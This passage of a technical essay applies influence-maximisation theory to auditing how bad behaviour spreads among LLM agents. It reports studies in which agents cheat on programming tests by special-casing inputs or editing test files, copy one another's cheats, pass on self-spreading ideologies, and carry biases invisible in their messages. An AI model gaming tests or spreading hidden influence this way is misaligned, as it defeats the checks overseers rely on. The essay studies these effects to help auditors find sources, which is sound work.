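*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* measures a response function directly. The prompt told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed supported a post, and the agent answered yes or no to sharing it. The researchers asked the small open model mistral:7b about four political posts, 200 times for each combination of m and k, with k up to 155. The response function f(m, k) is the fraction of yes answers.

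In the simulated networks, an agent that declined got another chance each time one more of its contacts shared the post. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − (1 − f(1, k)) × (1 − f(2, k)) × … × (1 − f(m, k)).

If f were a constant p, this would be the formula for independent exposures. In the decreasing cascade model, f(m, k) would be the chance that the mth contact succeeds after the earlier ones have failed, so it could not rise as m grows. The measured values mostly rise, from near zero when few contacts have shared to near one when all have.

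They can also break the weaker condition of Mossel and Roch. An agent with two sharing contacts out of ten shares with probability at most 0.01, so the second contact adds almost nothing to F. When all ten share, F is close to one, so the last eight contacts add about 0.12 each on average. If the contacts are documents the auditor could pick, later documents add more than earlier ones, and the 63% bound no longer applies.

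The responses to a single sharer show that the result depends on the post. The last column gives the tipping point, which is the fraction of agents, chosen at random, that must start the cascade for it to reach half the network. The researchers used the measured responses to calculate it for random networks in which agents have five contacts on average.

| Post | Shares when 1 of 2 contacts has | Shares when 1 of 3 contacts has | Tipping point |
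| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.00 | 0.82 | 5.8% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 0.69 | 0.23 | 13.5% |
| "Migration must be limited." | 0.41 | 0.20 | 10.2% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | 0.04 | 0.02 | 21.1% |

When an agent has three contacts, the first to share the gun post adds 0.82, so the other two together can add at most 0.18. When an agent has two contacts and the post is "Migration must be stopped", the first adds 0.04 and the second adds nearly all the rest. The same model with the same prompt can therefore show sharply diminishing returns from repeated exposure to one sentence and steeply growing returns for another.

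The tipping points are evidence against submodularity. If σ is submodular, each further randomly chosen seed adds no more on average than the one before, so a graph of final spread against the number of random seeds can never get steeper. In these networks, the final spread stays small below the tipping point and then jumps. Greedy selection works worst below the jump because it scores each candidate by what it adds to the current set, and one more seed adds very little until the set is close to tipping.

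Contacts that haven't shared a post make an agent less likely to share it. When one of an agent's two contacts has shared the police post, the agent shares it with probability 0.69, but adding a third contact that hasn't shared it reduces this to 0.23. The number of sharers also matters when the fraction is fixed. Twenty sharers out of 100 give a probability between 0.20 and 0.94, depending on the post, compared with at most 0.01 for two out of ten. An agent with 20 contacts becomes more likely than not to share when about six or seven have done so, and an agent with 152 contacts when about 12 to 18 have. An auditor who removed harmless sources from such an agent's reading could therefore make it more susceptible to the harmful ones. In the independent cascade model, by contrast, an edge has the same probability whatever else the agent reads.

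When the researchers replaced each agent with a random draw from the measured f(m, k), the simulated cascades closely matched those of the full populations. Averaging f over agents with different numbers of contacts made the predictions much worse. Measuring f in full took about two million queries per post. The results cover only one model, one prompt and agents without memory.

A second experiment found the same S shape with different content. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, told agents that some number of their ten peers had accepted a forecast of the next day's temperature in Boston. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B, both small open models. They needed more endorsements to adopt less plausible temperatures. For a plausible one, the chance of adoption reached 50% with three expert peers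 or about nine unreliable ones. Agents whose instructions described them as credulous adopted even implausible forecasts from one peer, and those described as hardened sceptics never adopted any. An auditor might therefore find growing returns from additional endorsements for most agents in a network, but not for a few that adopt any claim after the first.

Banerjee and Moghaddas also placed 30 agents on clustered and random networks with equal numbers of connections. For claims near the limit of what could spread, the forecast reached an average of 67% of agents in the clustered networks and 43% in the random ones. Clustering helps when an agent needs several endorsements, because its neighbours tend to adopt together. But in Vaid's networks, cheating seemed to spread slightly further in the random ones. Near the limit, identical populations ended with either almost everyone or only a few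 agents believing the forecast, so an expected spread of half the agents can describe an outcome that hardly ever happens.

Data from Moltbook can't settle which shape is typical in open use. Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, report that adoption rises with the number of exposures at a diminishing rate. They count an agent as adopting something when its post repeats a phrase of two to five words, so agents that use the same expression by coincidence also count. The diminishing rate also comes from a curve fitted to the log-odds of adoption, and the probability of adoption may at first rise faster as exposures add up. If exposures enter the curve as plain counts, the probability rises by 2.4 percentage points over the first five exposures and by 5.6 over the next five.

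### One, two or three cheats

Cheating on programming tests looks quite different. In one of Vaid's experiments, the shared record showed zero to three teammates whose cheats had passed the tests, with 78 agents for each combination of model and number of teammates. The percentages below are the shares of agents that cheated.

| Model | No cheat in view | One cheat | Three cheats | Three cheats if exposures were independent |
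| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | almost 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | 99.7% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

The last column isn't Vaid's, but it follows from the other percentages. For gpt-5.6-terra, the earlier estimate of p was 49%, so a single exposure fails with probability 0.51. With no cheat in view, 83% of agents didn't cheat. If three exposures acted independently, the share of agents cheating would be

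1 − 0.83 × 0.51³ = 0.89.

The observed 68% is far lower than independence predicts, and chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only 78 agents per condition. If the true rate with one cheat in view were 47%, roughly the bottom of its 95% interval, independence would still predict about 78% with three cheats, slightly above the top of the interval around 68%. For gpt-4.1, about five of the 78 agents did not cheat after seeing three cheats, whereas independence predicts fewer than one. The gpt-5.6-luna results are consistent with either possibility because nearly every agent cheats after one exposure.

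Further cheats therefore add less than they would if exposures acted independently, which does not harm greedy selection. For gpt-5.6-terra, the first cheat adds 41 percentage points and the next two together add 10. These numbers fit the decreasing cascade model well, because the first exposure succeeds 49% of the time, while each of the next two would have to succeed only about 13% of the time after the earlier ones had failed.

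Correlated susceptibility would explain the same numbers even if later exposures were no weaker. Suppose that just under a third of the gpt-5.6-terra agents would never cheat, perhaps because of the problem they were given, and that each exposure independently succeeds about 80% of the time among the rest. This also gives 17%, 58% and 68%. It is plausible because no agent in Vaid's large networks cheated on the second of the two problems. Giving many agents the same problem and checking whether resistance to one cheat predicts resistance to three could distinguish the two explanations.

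Greedy selection would keep its guarantee in either case. If the problem determines who can be influenced, σ is submodular for each problem, so its average over problems is too. But an auditor who estimated p from single exposures and assumed independence would overestimate the spread among agents with several cheating contacts. The guarantee would then apply to an incorrect σ, and the auditor could rank the sources wrongly.

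Some agents cheated without seeing any cheating, but Mossel and Roch assume that a node without active contacts never activates. An auditor can represent other causes of cheating by adding a permanently active node with an edge to every agent. Greedy selection then achieves at least 63% of the largest possible increase in cheating over what would have happened anyway.

Contacts that don't cheat can also make an agent more or less likely to cheat. When Vaid showed agents six honest teammates whose code had failed the faulty test, 14% cheated, while none of the agents shown an empty record did. Warnings reduced cheating. With one cheater among six teammates, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody posted a warning, 12 when one teammate did and 2 when two did. The first warning cut cheating to about a fifth of its previous level, and the second cut it to a sixth of what remained.

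A fixed set of warnings only lowers the transmission probabilities, so the model still applies. But if agents post warnings in response to cheating they have seen, one more cheater could trigger a warning that prevents more cheating than that cheater causes. Adding seeds could then reduce the expected spread, in which case the first step in the proof of the 63% bound no longer holds.

### Popularity counts and diverging worlds

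Many systems show agents a running total of earlier choices instead of individual messages. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such totals in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 168,480 agents on 13 models. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly written songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For every model, the researchers ran one population without counts and 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each. Agents in these worlds saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song, and in eight of the worlds they also saw the songs listed in order of popularity.

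The worlds started out identical apart from chance, but different songs became popular in them. Without counts, two randomly chosen halves of a population gave each song nearly the same share of recommendations. With counts, the shares differed far more from world to world, and for 12 of the 13 models the differences were larger when popularity also set the order of the list. In those worlds, for all 13 models, the choices of the first 30 agents predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to agents who saw no counts did.

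Early luck also tended to last. In an earlier experiment with human listeners, songs' popularity moved closer to their independent appeal over time in 15 of 16 worlds. Among the AI agents, it sometimes moved closer and sometimes further away, and the average change was about zero when lists were ordered by popularity. The comparison is only rough because the people heard real music and downloaded songs. Models that reason before answering were less susceptible than the others, but not reliably better at correcting an early mistake.

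Worlds can diverge even if returns don't grow. Suppose every agent copied the choice of one randomly selected predecessor. Each further recommendation for a song would add the same amount to its chance of being copied, but worlds would still diverge because later agents would keep copying whatever had become popular by accident. Hashemi and colleagues varied whether agents saw counts but didn't measure how the response changes with each additional recommendation, so their results leave open whether σ is submodular here.

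A popularity count is hard to represent as separate edges in a graph. Every earlier agent influences every later one through the same count, and since each agent can read only four songs, a recommendation for one song takes attention from the others. So an auditor can't calculate one agent's influence without knowing how popular the competing songs already are. When a bad item has become popular in such a system, the order of events is probably a better guide to its source than the agents' positions in the graph, and the first few dozen recommendations are the obvious ones to inspect.

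### Which behaviours keep the guarantee

The greedy guarantee best fits behaviours that an agent can adopt completely from a single example. A working cheat is one, because the agent can use it after seeing it once. A command to install a package that doesn't exist is probably another, although nobody has measured how agents' response to it changes with the number of exposures. Claims, opinions and posts fit badly when the agent learns mainly how many others support them, because one supporter is weak evidence but eight out of ten may look like consensus.

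This division rests on few experiments, which differ in more than the behaviour. The S-shaped responses come from small, older models that saw only a count, while Vaid's diminishing returns come from larger models that saw actual code. A count might influence a stronger model less, and a small model might need several examples before it could write its own cheat. Sorting behaviours by type alone is also risky, since the gun post and "Migration must be stopped" are both opinions, but the same agents responded to them in opposite ways.

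Before relying on greedy selection, an auditor can run a simple check. The auditor shows the agents no examples of the behaviour, then one, then two, and measures how much each example increases the behaviour. If the second example adds more than the first, the guarantee doesn't hold for those agents. Passing the check doesn't prove that the guarantee holds, because the third or fourth example could still add more than the one before it, as might happen for an agent with many contacts.

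If the check fails, the auditor can still simulate cascades with the measured responses, but should score groups of sources as well as single ones. A network of 10,000 nodes has about 50 million pairs, which is too many to simulate one by one. But two sources can reinforce each other only if their influence can reach a common agent, so the auditor can start with sources that share many readers. Greedy selection would tend to miss these pairs, because the second source looks redundant under the independence assumption.

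## Shared causes, changing content and recovery

An agent can start cheating without having seen anyone cheat, pass on something different from what it received, or stop cheating later. The independent cascade model allows none of this, because nodes outside the seed set activate only through an active neighbour and, under the third premise, always pick up the same behaviour and keep it.

### Similar agents that fail together

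Suppose a company runs many pairs of agents, A and B, in which A's output reaches B. Both agents in a pair run on the same model. Half of the pairs use a model that cheats on 80% of tasks, and the other half use one that cheats on 10%. No agent influences any other, and the auditor doesn't know which pairs use which model.

Both agents cheat in 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.1² = 32.5% of cases, and A cheats in 45%. B therefore cheats in 0.325/0.45 = 72% of the cases where A cheated and 23% of the cases where A did not. With these two rates, the formula for the transmission probability gives 64%, although the true value is zero. Within each model, B cheats equally often whether or not A did, so the estimate falls to zero if the auditor separates the pairs by model.

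Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that the problem is general. Their example is two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Joey may have inspired Ian, but they may also have become friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may have been collapsing. Restraining Joey will tend to keep Ian from jumping only if Joey influences Ian. For any two linked nodes i and j with traits that nobody has recorded, the argument is:

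1. What j did earlier gives information about j's traits.
2. Similar nodes tend to be linked, so j's traits give information about i's traits.
3. i's traits affect what i does next.

So j's past behaviour predicts i's later behaviour even if j has no influence on i. Knowing who acted first or which way the link points doesn't solve the problem. Shalizi and Thomas simulate a network with no influence in which the correlation is still stronger in the direction of a one-way link, an asymmetry that some researchers had taken as a sign of influence.

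An auditor could also make the opposite mistake and blame a model for a fault that its agents picked up from one another. A trait, such as running on a particular model, can predict a behaviour well without affecting it if the behaviour has spread among nodes that share the trait.

Linked nodes may also share an environment, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate source of confounding. For example, Moltbook's agents all fetch the same instruction file.

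An auditor of AI agents has an easier task than a sociologist, because the auditor can often look up which model and instructions each agent uses. The auditor can also run an experiment that is impossible with people, which is to make agent A cheat and see whether its neighbour B does too. Shalizi and Thomas describe a check from earlier research on people that takes less work. It uses a third node that resembles the neighbour but can't influence the node in question. For agents, the auditor could run a second copy of A on the same task and keep its output away from B. If the copy's cheating predicts B's cheating as well as A's does, the correlation between A and B is not evidence that the edge between them carries the behaviour.

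### Cheating without an example

When Vaid tested agents alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round (133 of 408), when the shared record was still empty and no agent could have seen another one cheat. Vaid attributed the difference to one line in the team instructions, which told agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. When agents working alone received this line, 30 of 68 cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated without it.

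A team of 16 would thus begin with about five cheaters. Searching their teammates' messages would not reveal the source, which is a line in the instructions that all the agents read. Greedy selection can find it only if the auditor's graph has a node for the instructions, with an edge to every agent.

When the auditor can't identify a cause, the closest available fix is to add a background activation rate to the model. In *Influence Maximization with Spontaneous User Adoption* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2019), each node u activates by itself with probability q(u), or with probability 1 if it is chosen as a seed. Sun and colleagues prove that the expected spread remains submodular and that adding a seed never reduces it, so greedy selection still reaches at least 1 − 1/e − ε of the optimum.

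That guarantee can be useless if the background rate is high. If 700 of 1,000 agents would cheat anyway, even an empty seed set achieves at least 70% of the largest possible spread. The auditor should therefore apply the guarantee to the increase over the background, as with the permanently active node described earlier. Greedy selection picks the same nodes whether or not the background is subtracted.

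Sun and colleagues assume that nodes activate spontaneously and independently of one another, but agents with the same model or instructions may not. The guarantee also holds in this case, because averaging over the possible states of the shared cause preserves submodularity. But the auditor needs to include the shared cause in the simulations, or the values of σ will be wrong.

Sun and colleagues also define a score that credits each activation to the self-activated node whose influence arrived first, which is closer to what an auditor wants to know. Suppose agents a and b each originate a fault half the time, both reach the same ten readers with certainty, and either is equally likely to get there first. Each agent's score is 0.5 for itself plus 10 × (0.25 + 0.125) = 3.75 for the readers, or 4.25. The two scores sum to 8.5, the expected number of active nodes.

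Each activation has only one owner, so the scores add up and the best k nodes are the k with the highest scores. In tests on real networks, the algorithm for this score found clearly better sets of nodes than algorithms that ignored the background rates. When the aim was only to maximise total spread, including the background rates made little difference.

### Drifting opinions and missing checks

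Groups of agents can also change together when nobody is trying to influence them. Nasim and Fay (2026), in *Competing Influence in LLM Populations*, gave 30 agents running on the same model different personas and starting opinions about a claim. Each agent followed four others on average and rewrote its opinion every round. A separate model scored the opinions from −1 (full rejection) to +1 (full acceptance). Some runs included campaign agents that argued for or against the claim, while matched runs with the same network, personas and starting opinions had no campaign agents.

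Without a campaign, the average opinion still moved by −0.15 on the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism and by +0.15 on the claim that vaccination has greatly reduced child deaths. On the autism claim, this drift accounted for about two fifths of the raw change in the runs where both sides campaigned. Opinions also became more alike on all eight claims, with variance falling by 29% to 45%.

An auditor who attributed the whole change to the campaigners would overestimate their influence. Some of the drift also came from the agents influencing one another, since they were reading one another. Separating that influence from the model's own leanings would require further runs in which each agent revises its opinion alone.

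Some team failures don't involve spread. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The task was to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases and the business goal was to keep costs down, and no program could meet both. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

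Nobody had planted a bad agent. The programmers each worked on their own part of the program and couldn't message one another. In the teams with large gaps, agents tested the whole program less often, noticed harm to patients less often and were less likely to try to fix it. Across all five models, these three behaviours statistically account for 84% of the gap.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker on a second task, a news recommender, where the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models. The model that scored the transcripts was also given the outcome of each run, although it had to quote evidence for every finding. A more direct test changed who was responsible. When the manager put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to edit any file, the share of sepsis cases that teams caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points.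 Replacing the whole team with a single agent raised it by 24 points.

A background rate can describe how often such teams fail, but it doesn't help to find the cause, which is how they divide their work. No programmer is the source, and removing one would probably leave the problem in place. An auditor could treat each team as a single node, and the greedy algorithm's guarantee would still hold for the graph of teams, but the result wouldn't show what to fix inside a team.

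### What counts as the same behaviour

Papadopoulos and colleagues followed ideas through up to ten successive agents. They counted an agent as infected if its files contained something it was likely to pass on, and they questioned each infected agent to find out whether it still held the original ideology. For some starting messages, the infection rate stayed steady while the ideology score fell.

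The agents passed the ideas on in their own words, often in a form that other agents would find easier to accept, and the ideas also blended with the agents' default instructions. A message about the supremacy of AI became a plan to stay idle until humans supplied a goal, and one about American dominance became a statement that agents depend on Linux computers. Messages with an instruction to copy them word for word changed less.

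An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same network depending on whether they count infected agents or agents with the ideology. Suppose each meeting infects the other agent with probability 0.55, and a newly infected agent keeps its source's ideology with probability 0.7. The ideology then passes with probability 0.55 × 0.7 = 0.385. If every agent meets two others, an infected agent infects 1.1 others on average, so infections tend to grow. But an agent with the ideology passes it to only 0.77 others on average, so the ideology dies out.

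Defining cheating by its exact wording would be too narrow, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own code. Vaid counted a submission as a cheat if it passed the faulty test by singling out particular test inputs, by adjusting a value against the stated rules or by changing the test file. A general formula that happened to fit the visible tests counted as honest. Such a definition is hard to automate. At first, only 78% of the submissions that Vaid's software flagged were cheats, but a revision raised this to over 99%.

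The seeds need the same check. Nasim and Fay assigned one campaign agent to argue that the MMR vaccine causes autism, but it argued the opposite in 97% of its messages. An auditor who relied on the assigned role would have wrongly recorded this agent as a source of misinformation.

The smallest fix is to track the original and altered versions separately. If an altered version doesn't stop an agent from adopting the original later, the original spreads as an ordinary cascade with a lower transmission probability, such as 0.385 above, and greedy selection keeps its guarantee. If agents keep whichever version arrives first, the guarantee can fail. An altered version from an extra seed might reach an agent early and block the original, so that fewer agents hold the original than without that seed.

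### Agents that lose the behaviour

A context reset can end an infection, even if the agent has written the idea to its files. In experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, infected agents with a coding task often focused on their project files and failed to pass the idea on.

An influence can also fade because later agents check it against their own evidence. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, asked chains of three agents whether voters should recall each of 32 Taiwanese officials. All the agents had the same official evidence, but only the first also saw ten real social media comments that mostly favoured recall. Each agent passed its judgement and reasons to the next.

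On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent by 0.171 towards recall, the second by 0.105 and the third by 0.078, so the effect shrank by 54% over two handoffs. When an agent received a judgement that differed from the one it reached from the evidence alone, it changed the judgement 42% of the time, and on average it moved about a quarter of the way back to its own view. More of the effect survived when every agent could see the comments, and much less survived when agents passed on only their judgement and confidence without reasons.

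Strictly speaking, this is weakening transmission rather than recovery, because the third agent had never held the first agent's view. Nasim and Fay followed the same agents over time and found that the campaigns' effect didn't move back towards zero on any of the eight claims in the eight rounds after the campaigns ended. Those agents had no collection of evidence to consult, only their own opinions and those of the agents they followed, which may explain the difference.

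To model recovery, the auditor can give each agent one node per round. An edge runs from each node to the same agent's node in the next round, and its probability is the chance that the agent keeps the behaviour. Other edges run to the nodes of the agent's contacts in the next round, with the usual transmission probabilities. This is an ordinary independent cascade on a larger graph. If all seeds start in the first round, greedy selection keeps its guarantee relative to the best set of first-round seeds.

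The objective is now the total number of rounds that agents spend active, which can change the ranking. Not counting its own node, a document that activates ten agents for one round each contributes 10 agent-rounds, while one that activates four agents for five rounds each contributes 20.

If agents become immune after recovering, the guarantee still holds for the number that are ever active. The auditor can randomly draw in advance how long each agent would stay active and which contacts it would reach in that time. An agent then becomes active at some point only if a chain of these contacts links it to one of the initially active agents, as in the original proof.

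### Warnings that reduce spread

Resistance can also spread. When Papadopoulos and colleagues added a warning about self-spreading ideas to some agents' instructions, those agents often persuaded the infected agent they met to rewrite its own instructions.

In Vaid's large networks, honest agents' warnings cut cheating from 30% to 12%. In smaller teams where the record didn't label the cheat as accepted, a warning in the team chat cut cheating from 54 to 18 of 84 agents. A message from the cheater endorsing the cheat had no measurable effect. Timing probably matters too. After a warning, 82% of agents still cheated if the record had already labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if it had no label.

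If cheating itself triggers the warnings, an extra source can reduce the total spread. Suppose document y will pass a cheat to ten agents tomorrow, so σ({y}) = 11. Document x contains the same cheat, but its only reader is a careful agent that never cheats on seeing x. It reads x today and immediately warns the other ten, who then ignore y. With both documents in the seed set, only the documents themselves are active:

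σ({x, y}) = 2.

Adding x lowers the expected spread from 11 to 2. Since σ can now fall when the seed set grows, it is no longer monotone, and the 63% bound no longer applies. An auditor who removed x because it contains a cheat would also remove the warning, and ten agents would cheat.

Submodularity can fail as well. Suppose a third document, z, converts the careful agent to cheating before it reads x, so that it never sends the warning. Adding y to {x} then increases the spread by 1, but adding y to {x, z} increases it by 11. The guarantee no longer holds, and no general correction to the greedy rule will restore it, because a source may do nothing except disable a defence that matters only when other sources are present.

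The closest fix is a model of competing cascades, in which the cheat and the warning spread at the same time. Greedy selection keeps its guarantee if the warnings start and travel independently of the cheating, even if they only make agents less likely to cheat. The auditor can then sample the times of all the warnings in advance. A cheat reaches an agent if it can travel along some path quickly enough for every attempt to spread it to succeed. Whether a path works doesn't depend on the other seeds, so the set of agents reached from several seeds is again the union of the sets reached from each. Sun and colleagues prove the guarantee for a related model, in which a seed gets credit only for nodes it reaches before any self-activated node does.

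Vaid's networks may satisfy this condition, because the honest agents were in place from the start and warned that the test was faulty. A network does not satisfy it if a monitoring agent raises an alarm only after finding a cheat. The auditor can simulate the cheats and alarms together in such a network and compare whole sets of sources, but greedy selection is not guaranteed to find a good set.

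### Carriers that look clean

In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found that a bias in one agent could pass through a chain of six agents, although their messages never mentioned what the bias favoured. Biases weakened along the chain, but some were still detectable in the last agent. The effect on truthfulness was small. In chains of three agents, biases chosen to make the first agent either more or less truthful changed its average accuracy on questions about common misconceptions by 1.0 percentage point, and the third agent's by 0.4.

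Hsu and colleagues found a larger effect that was also hard to detect. The first agent's explanations of its judgements repeated a claim from the comments only 4.9% of the time. When an explanation repeated no claims, the judgement had still moved by 0.147 on average. The explanations became more negative in tone, but an auditor searching for borrowed claims would have missed the influence in nearly all of them.

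A clean message can therefore be very weak evidence that an agent hasn't absorbed the comments. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that an agent has absorbed them, and that an agent that hasn't would never repeat them. After reading an explanation that repeats none of them, the auditor should still put the chance at 0.5 × 0.951 / (0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5), or about 49%. A backward search that stops at every agent with a clean message would usually stop too early.

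An auditor can fix this by giving each node two labels, one for carrying the behaviour and one for showing it. If carrying spreads as an independent cascade, greedy selection keeps its approximation guarantee, and the auditor can weight each node by the harm it would do as a carrier. Data on carrying is hard to get, because the auditor observes only which nodes show the behaviour.

Testing an agent can reveal that it is a carrier even if nothing in its messages looks wrong. Hsu and colleagues recorded each model's judgement from the official evidence alone, then measured how far the agents in the chain departed from it. An auditor could similarly give a fresh copy of an agent the same task and evidence, without the messages from its neighbours, and look for a consistent difference between the copy's responses and the original agent's. The auditor would have to repeat the comparison many times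 to detect an effect as small as the one on truthfulness.

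## Estimating the graph, and tests of choosing nodes by position

Greedy selection needs a transmission probability for every edge, and an auditor starts with none. The fourth premise is that the auditor can learn the graph and its probabilities well enough to pick the right nodes. Researchers who study people have mostly had to infer these probabilities from records of who acted after whom. With AI agents, an auditor can often measure them directly, which is much better, but only for edges the auditor knows about.

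### Learning probabilities from a log

Saito, Nakano and Kimura (2008), in *Prediction of Information Diffusion Probabilities for Independent Cascade Model*, start from a log of past cascades that lists which nodes became active at each step. They look for the probabilities that make this log most likely. The likelihood of the log is a product of two kinds of factor:

1. If a node w became active just after its neighbours a and b did, at least one of their attempts succeeded. The factor is 1 − (1 − p(a,w)) × (1 − p(b,w)), with one more term for each further neighbour.
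2. If a neighbour v became active and w didn't follow, v's attempt failed. The factor is 1 − p(v,w).

When several neighbours were active, the log doesn't record whose attempt succeeded. Saito and colleagues start with a guess for every probability. They use these guesses to give each neighbour a credit equal to the probability that its own attempt succeeded, given that at least one did. They then re-estimate the probabilities from the credits and repeat until the values settle.

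Suppose agent w reads the work of agents a and b, and a log of 75 tasks shows how often w cheated just after them.

| Who had just cheated | Tasks | Tasks in which w followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| only a | 25 | 10 |
| only b | 25 | 5 |
| both | 25 | 13 |

The estimates settle at p(a,w) = 0.4 and p(b,w) = 0.2. With these values, at least one of two attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.52. In each of the 13 joint successes, a gets a credit of 0.4/0.52 = 0.77 and b gets 0.2/0.52 = 0.38. The credits add up to more than 1 because both attempts can succeed. Agent a then has 10 + 13 × 0.77 = 20 successes in 50 attempts, and b has 10 in 50. These give 0.4 and 0.2 again.

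*Learning Influence Probabilities in Social Networks* (Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan, 2010) proposes simpler rules for very large logs. One splits the credit equally among the neighbours who acted earlier. In the example, a would get (10 + 6.5)/50 = 0.33 and b (5 + 6.5)/50 = 0.23, so the rule makes the two sources look more alike than they are.

With some logs, the auditor can't separate the influence of two sources. If a and b had always cheated together, the auditor would know only that w followed in 13 of 25 tasks. Any pair of probabilities for which both attempts fail 48% of the time would fit the log equally well, including 0.52 for a and zero for b, or the reverse.

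We also can't tell from a log whether an edge is real. In the earlier example of paired agents that shared a model and never influenced each other, B cheated in 72% of the cases where A had cheated. The method would give the edge from A to B a probability of 0.72, because it attributes every activation to a neighbour.

### Measuring edges by experiment

An auditor who can run copies of an agent can measure an edge directly by replaying realistic contexts with and without the neighbour's bad output. This works even for two sources that always occur together in practice.

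The number of runs is manageable. If the agent never fails without the contact and the true probability is near 0.5, about 100 runs per edge give an estimate accurate to within 10 percentage points, 19 times out of 20. A network with 300 edges would need about 30,000 runs, but edges that join the same kinds of agents through the same channel could share a measurement, which would greatly reduce the total.

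Choosing the contexts is harder. In Vaid's large networks, a cheat spread on one programming problem and never on another, so the auditor has to sample the tasks the agents actually do. Human users and other companies' agents usually can't be copied and re-run, so the auditor has to rely on logs for them.

Knowing which messages were available to an agent isn't enough either. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, distinguish exposure, meaning what an agent could read, from realised influence. In their experiments, software gives each source j of agent i a score s_ij, which is the share of i's exposure that comes from j multiplied by a measure of how central j is. It then converts the scores into weights:

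C_ij = s_ij^(1/β) / (the sum of s_ik^(1/β) over all of i's sources k).

The number β is the attention width. If an agent's three sources have scores of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the weights equal the scores when β = 1. When β = 0.1, the software raises every score to the tenth power, and the first source gets 99.9% of the weight. The agent's context includes only the top sources that together make up 90% of the weight, so it excludes the other two.

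In one of the test problems, a team had to choose a shelter after a chemical spill. Three agents each held one useful fact, and a fourth held none. With β = 0.1, the fourth agent read one message and chose a camp that was unreachable because the road had washed out. With β = 10, it read all three messages and chose correctly. The exposure graph was the same in both runs, but in the first, two of the three edges into that agent carried no information.

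Liu and colleagues set β themselves, so the experiment shows the effect of filtering but doesn't measure how much real agents filter. But many real systems cut or rank what goes into a context, so an auditor should record the text that reached the model. A graph built from the list of files the agent had permission to open would include many edges that were never used.

### How small errors change the best set

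Suppose source A is the root of a tree ten levels deep, with about 2,000 agents, in which every agent has two readers. Source B has ten readers and always activates all of them, so σ({B}) = 11. If every edge in A's tree has transmission probability 0.5, each level contains one active agent on average and σ({A}) is also 11. But σ({A}) falls to 6.9 if the probability is 0.45 and rises to 18.5 if it is 0.55. An error of five percentage points in this shared probability can therefore make A look much better or much worse than B.

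Errors of that size are harmless only if they are independent, because overestimates on some edges then roughly cancel underestimates on others. If the auditor's test tasks are a little easier to cheat on than real ones, or a new model version is slightly more credulous, the estimates for every edge are off in the same direction and the errors don't cancel.

Ordinary noise seems to matter less in practice. In *A Data-Based Approach to Social Influence Maximization* (2011), Goyal, Bonchi and Lakshmanan randomly changed each learned probability by up to 20%, and greedy selection still chose mostly the same people. When they replaced the learned probabilities with common rules of thumb, such as one fixed probability for all edges, the new seed sets had almost nobody in common with the old one. This is a good reason to distrust any ranking of AI agents based on assumed probabilities.

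In *Stability of Influence Maximization*, He and Kempe (2014) ask how much a seed set's spread could change if each edge probability is known only to within an interval. They first believed that a standard algorithm could estimate the worst case, but other researchers found a counterexample. The corrected result is that no fast algorithm can approximate it to any useful degree on every graph, unless P = NP. An auditor can still redraw the probabilities within their error ranges, repeat greedy selection a few hundred times and count how often each node is selected. Some of the redraws should raise or lower all the probabilities together.

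### Robust influence maximisation

A different response is to look for a seed set that does reasonably well whatever the true probabilities are. He and Kempe's *Robust Influence Maximization* (2016) starts from a list of scenarios, each with its own σ, and maximises

ρ(S) = the smallest value, over all scenarios, of σ(S) / OPT,

where OPT is the largest spread that k seeds can achieve in that scenario. Dividing by OPT stops the scenario with the largest cascades from deciding everything.

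For A and B above, suppose the scenarios are 0.45 and 0.55 and the budget is one node. Choosing A achieves 6.9/11 = 62% of the optimum in the first scenario and 100% in the second, so ρ is 62%. Choosing B achieves 100% in the first and 11/18.5 = 59% in the second, so ρ is 59%. Neither choice is very good, but inspecting both A and B would achieve at least 100% of the one-node optimum in each scenario.

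Guaranteeing robustness generally requires extra inspections. The minimum of several submodular functions needn't be submodular, and He and Kempe prove that no fast algorithm can guarantee a useful fraction of the best ρ with only k seeds, unless P = NP. An algorithm can reach 1 − 1/e of the best value for k seeds if it may use more than k, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of scenarios. For 20 scenarios the logarithm is about 3, so an auditor who planned to open five repositories would have to open 15 or more. He and Kempe found that even simple methods did fairly well on real networks, so the worst case may be rare.

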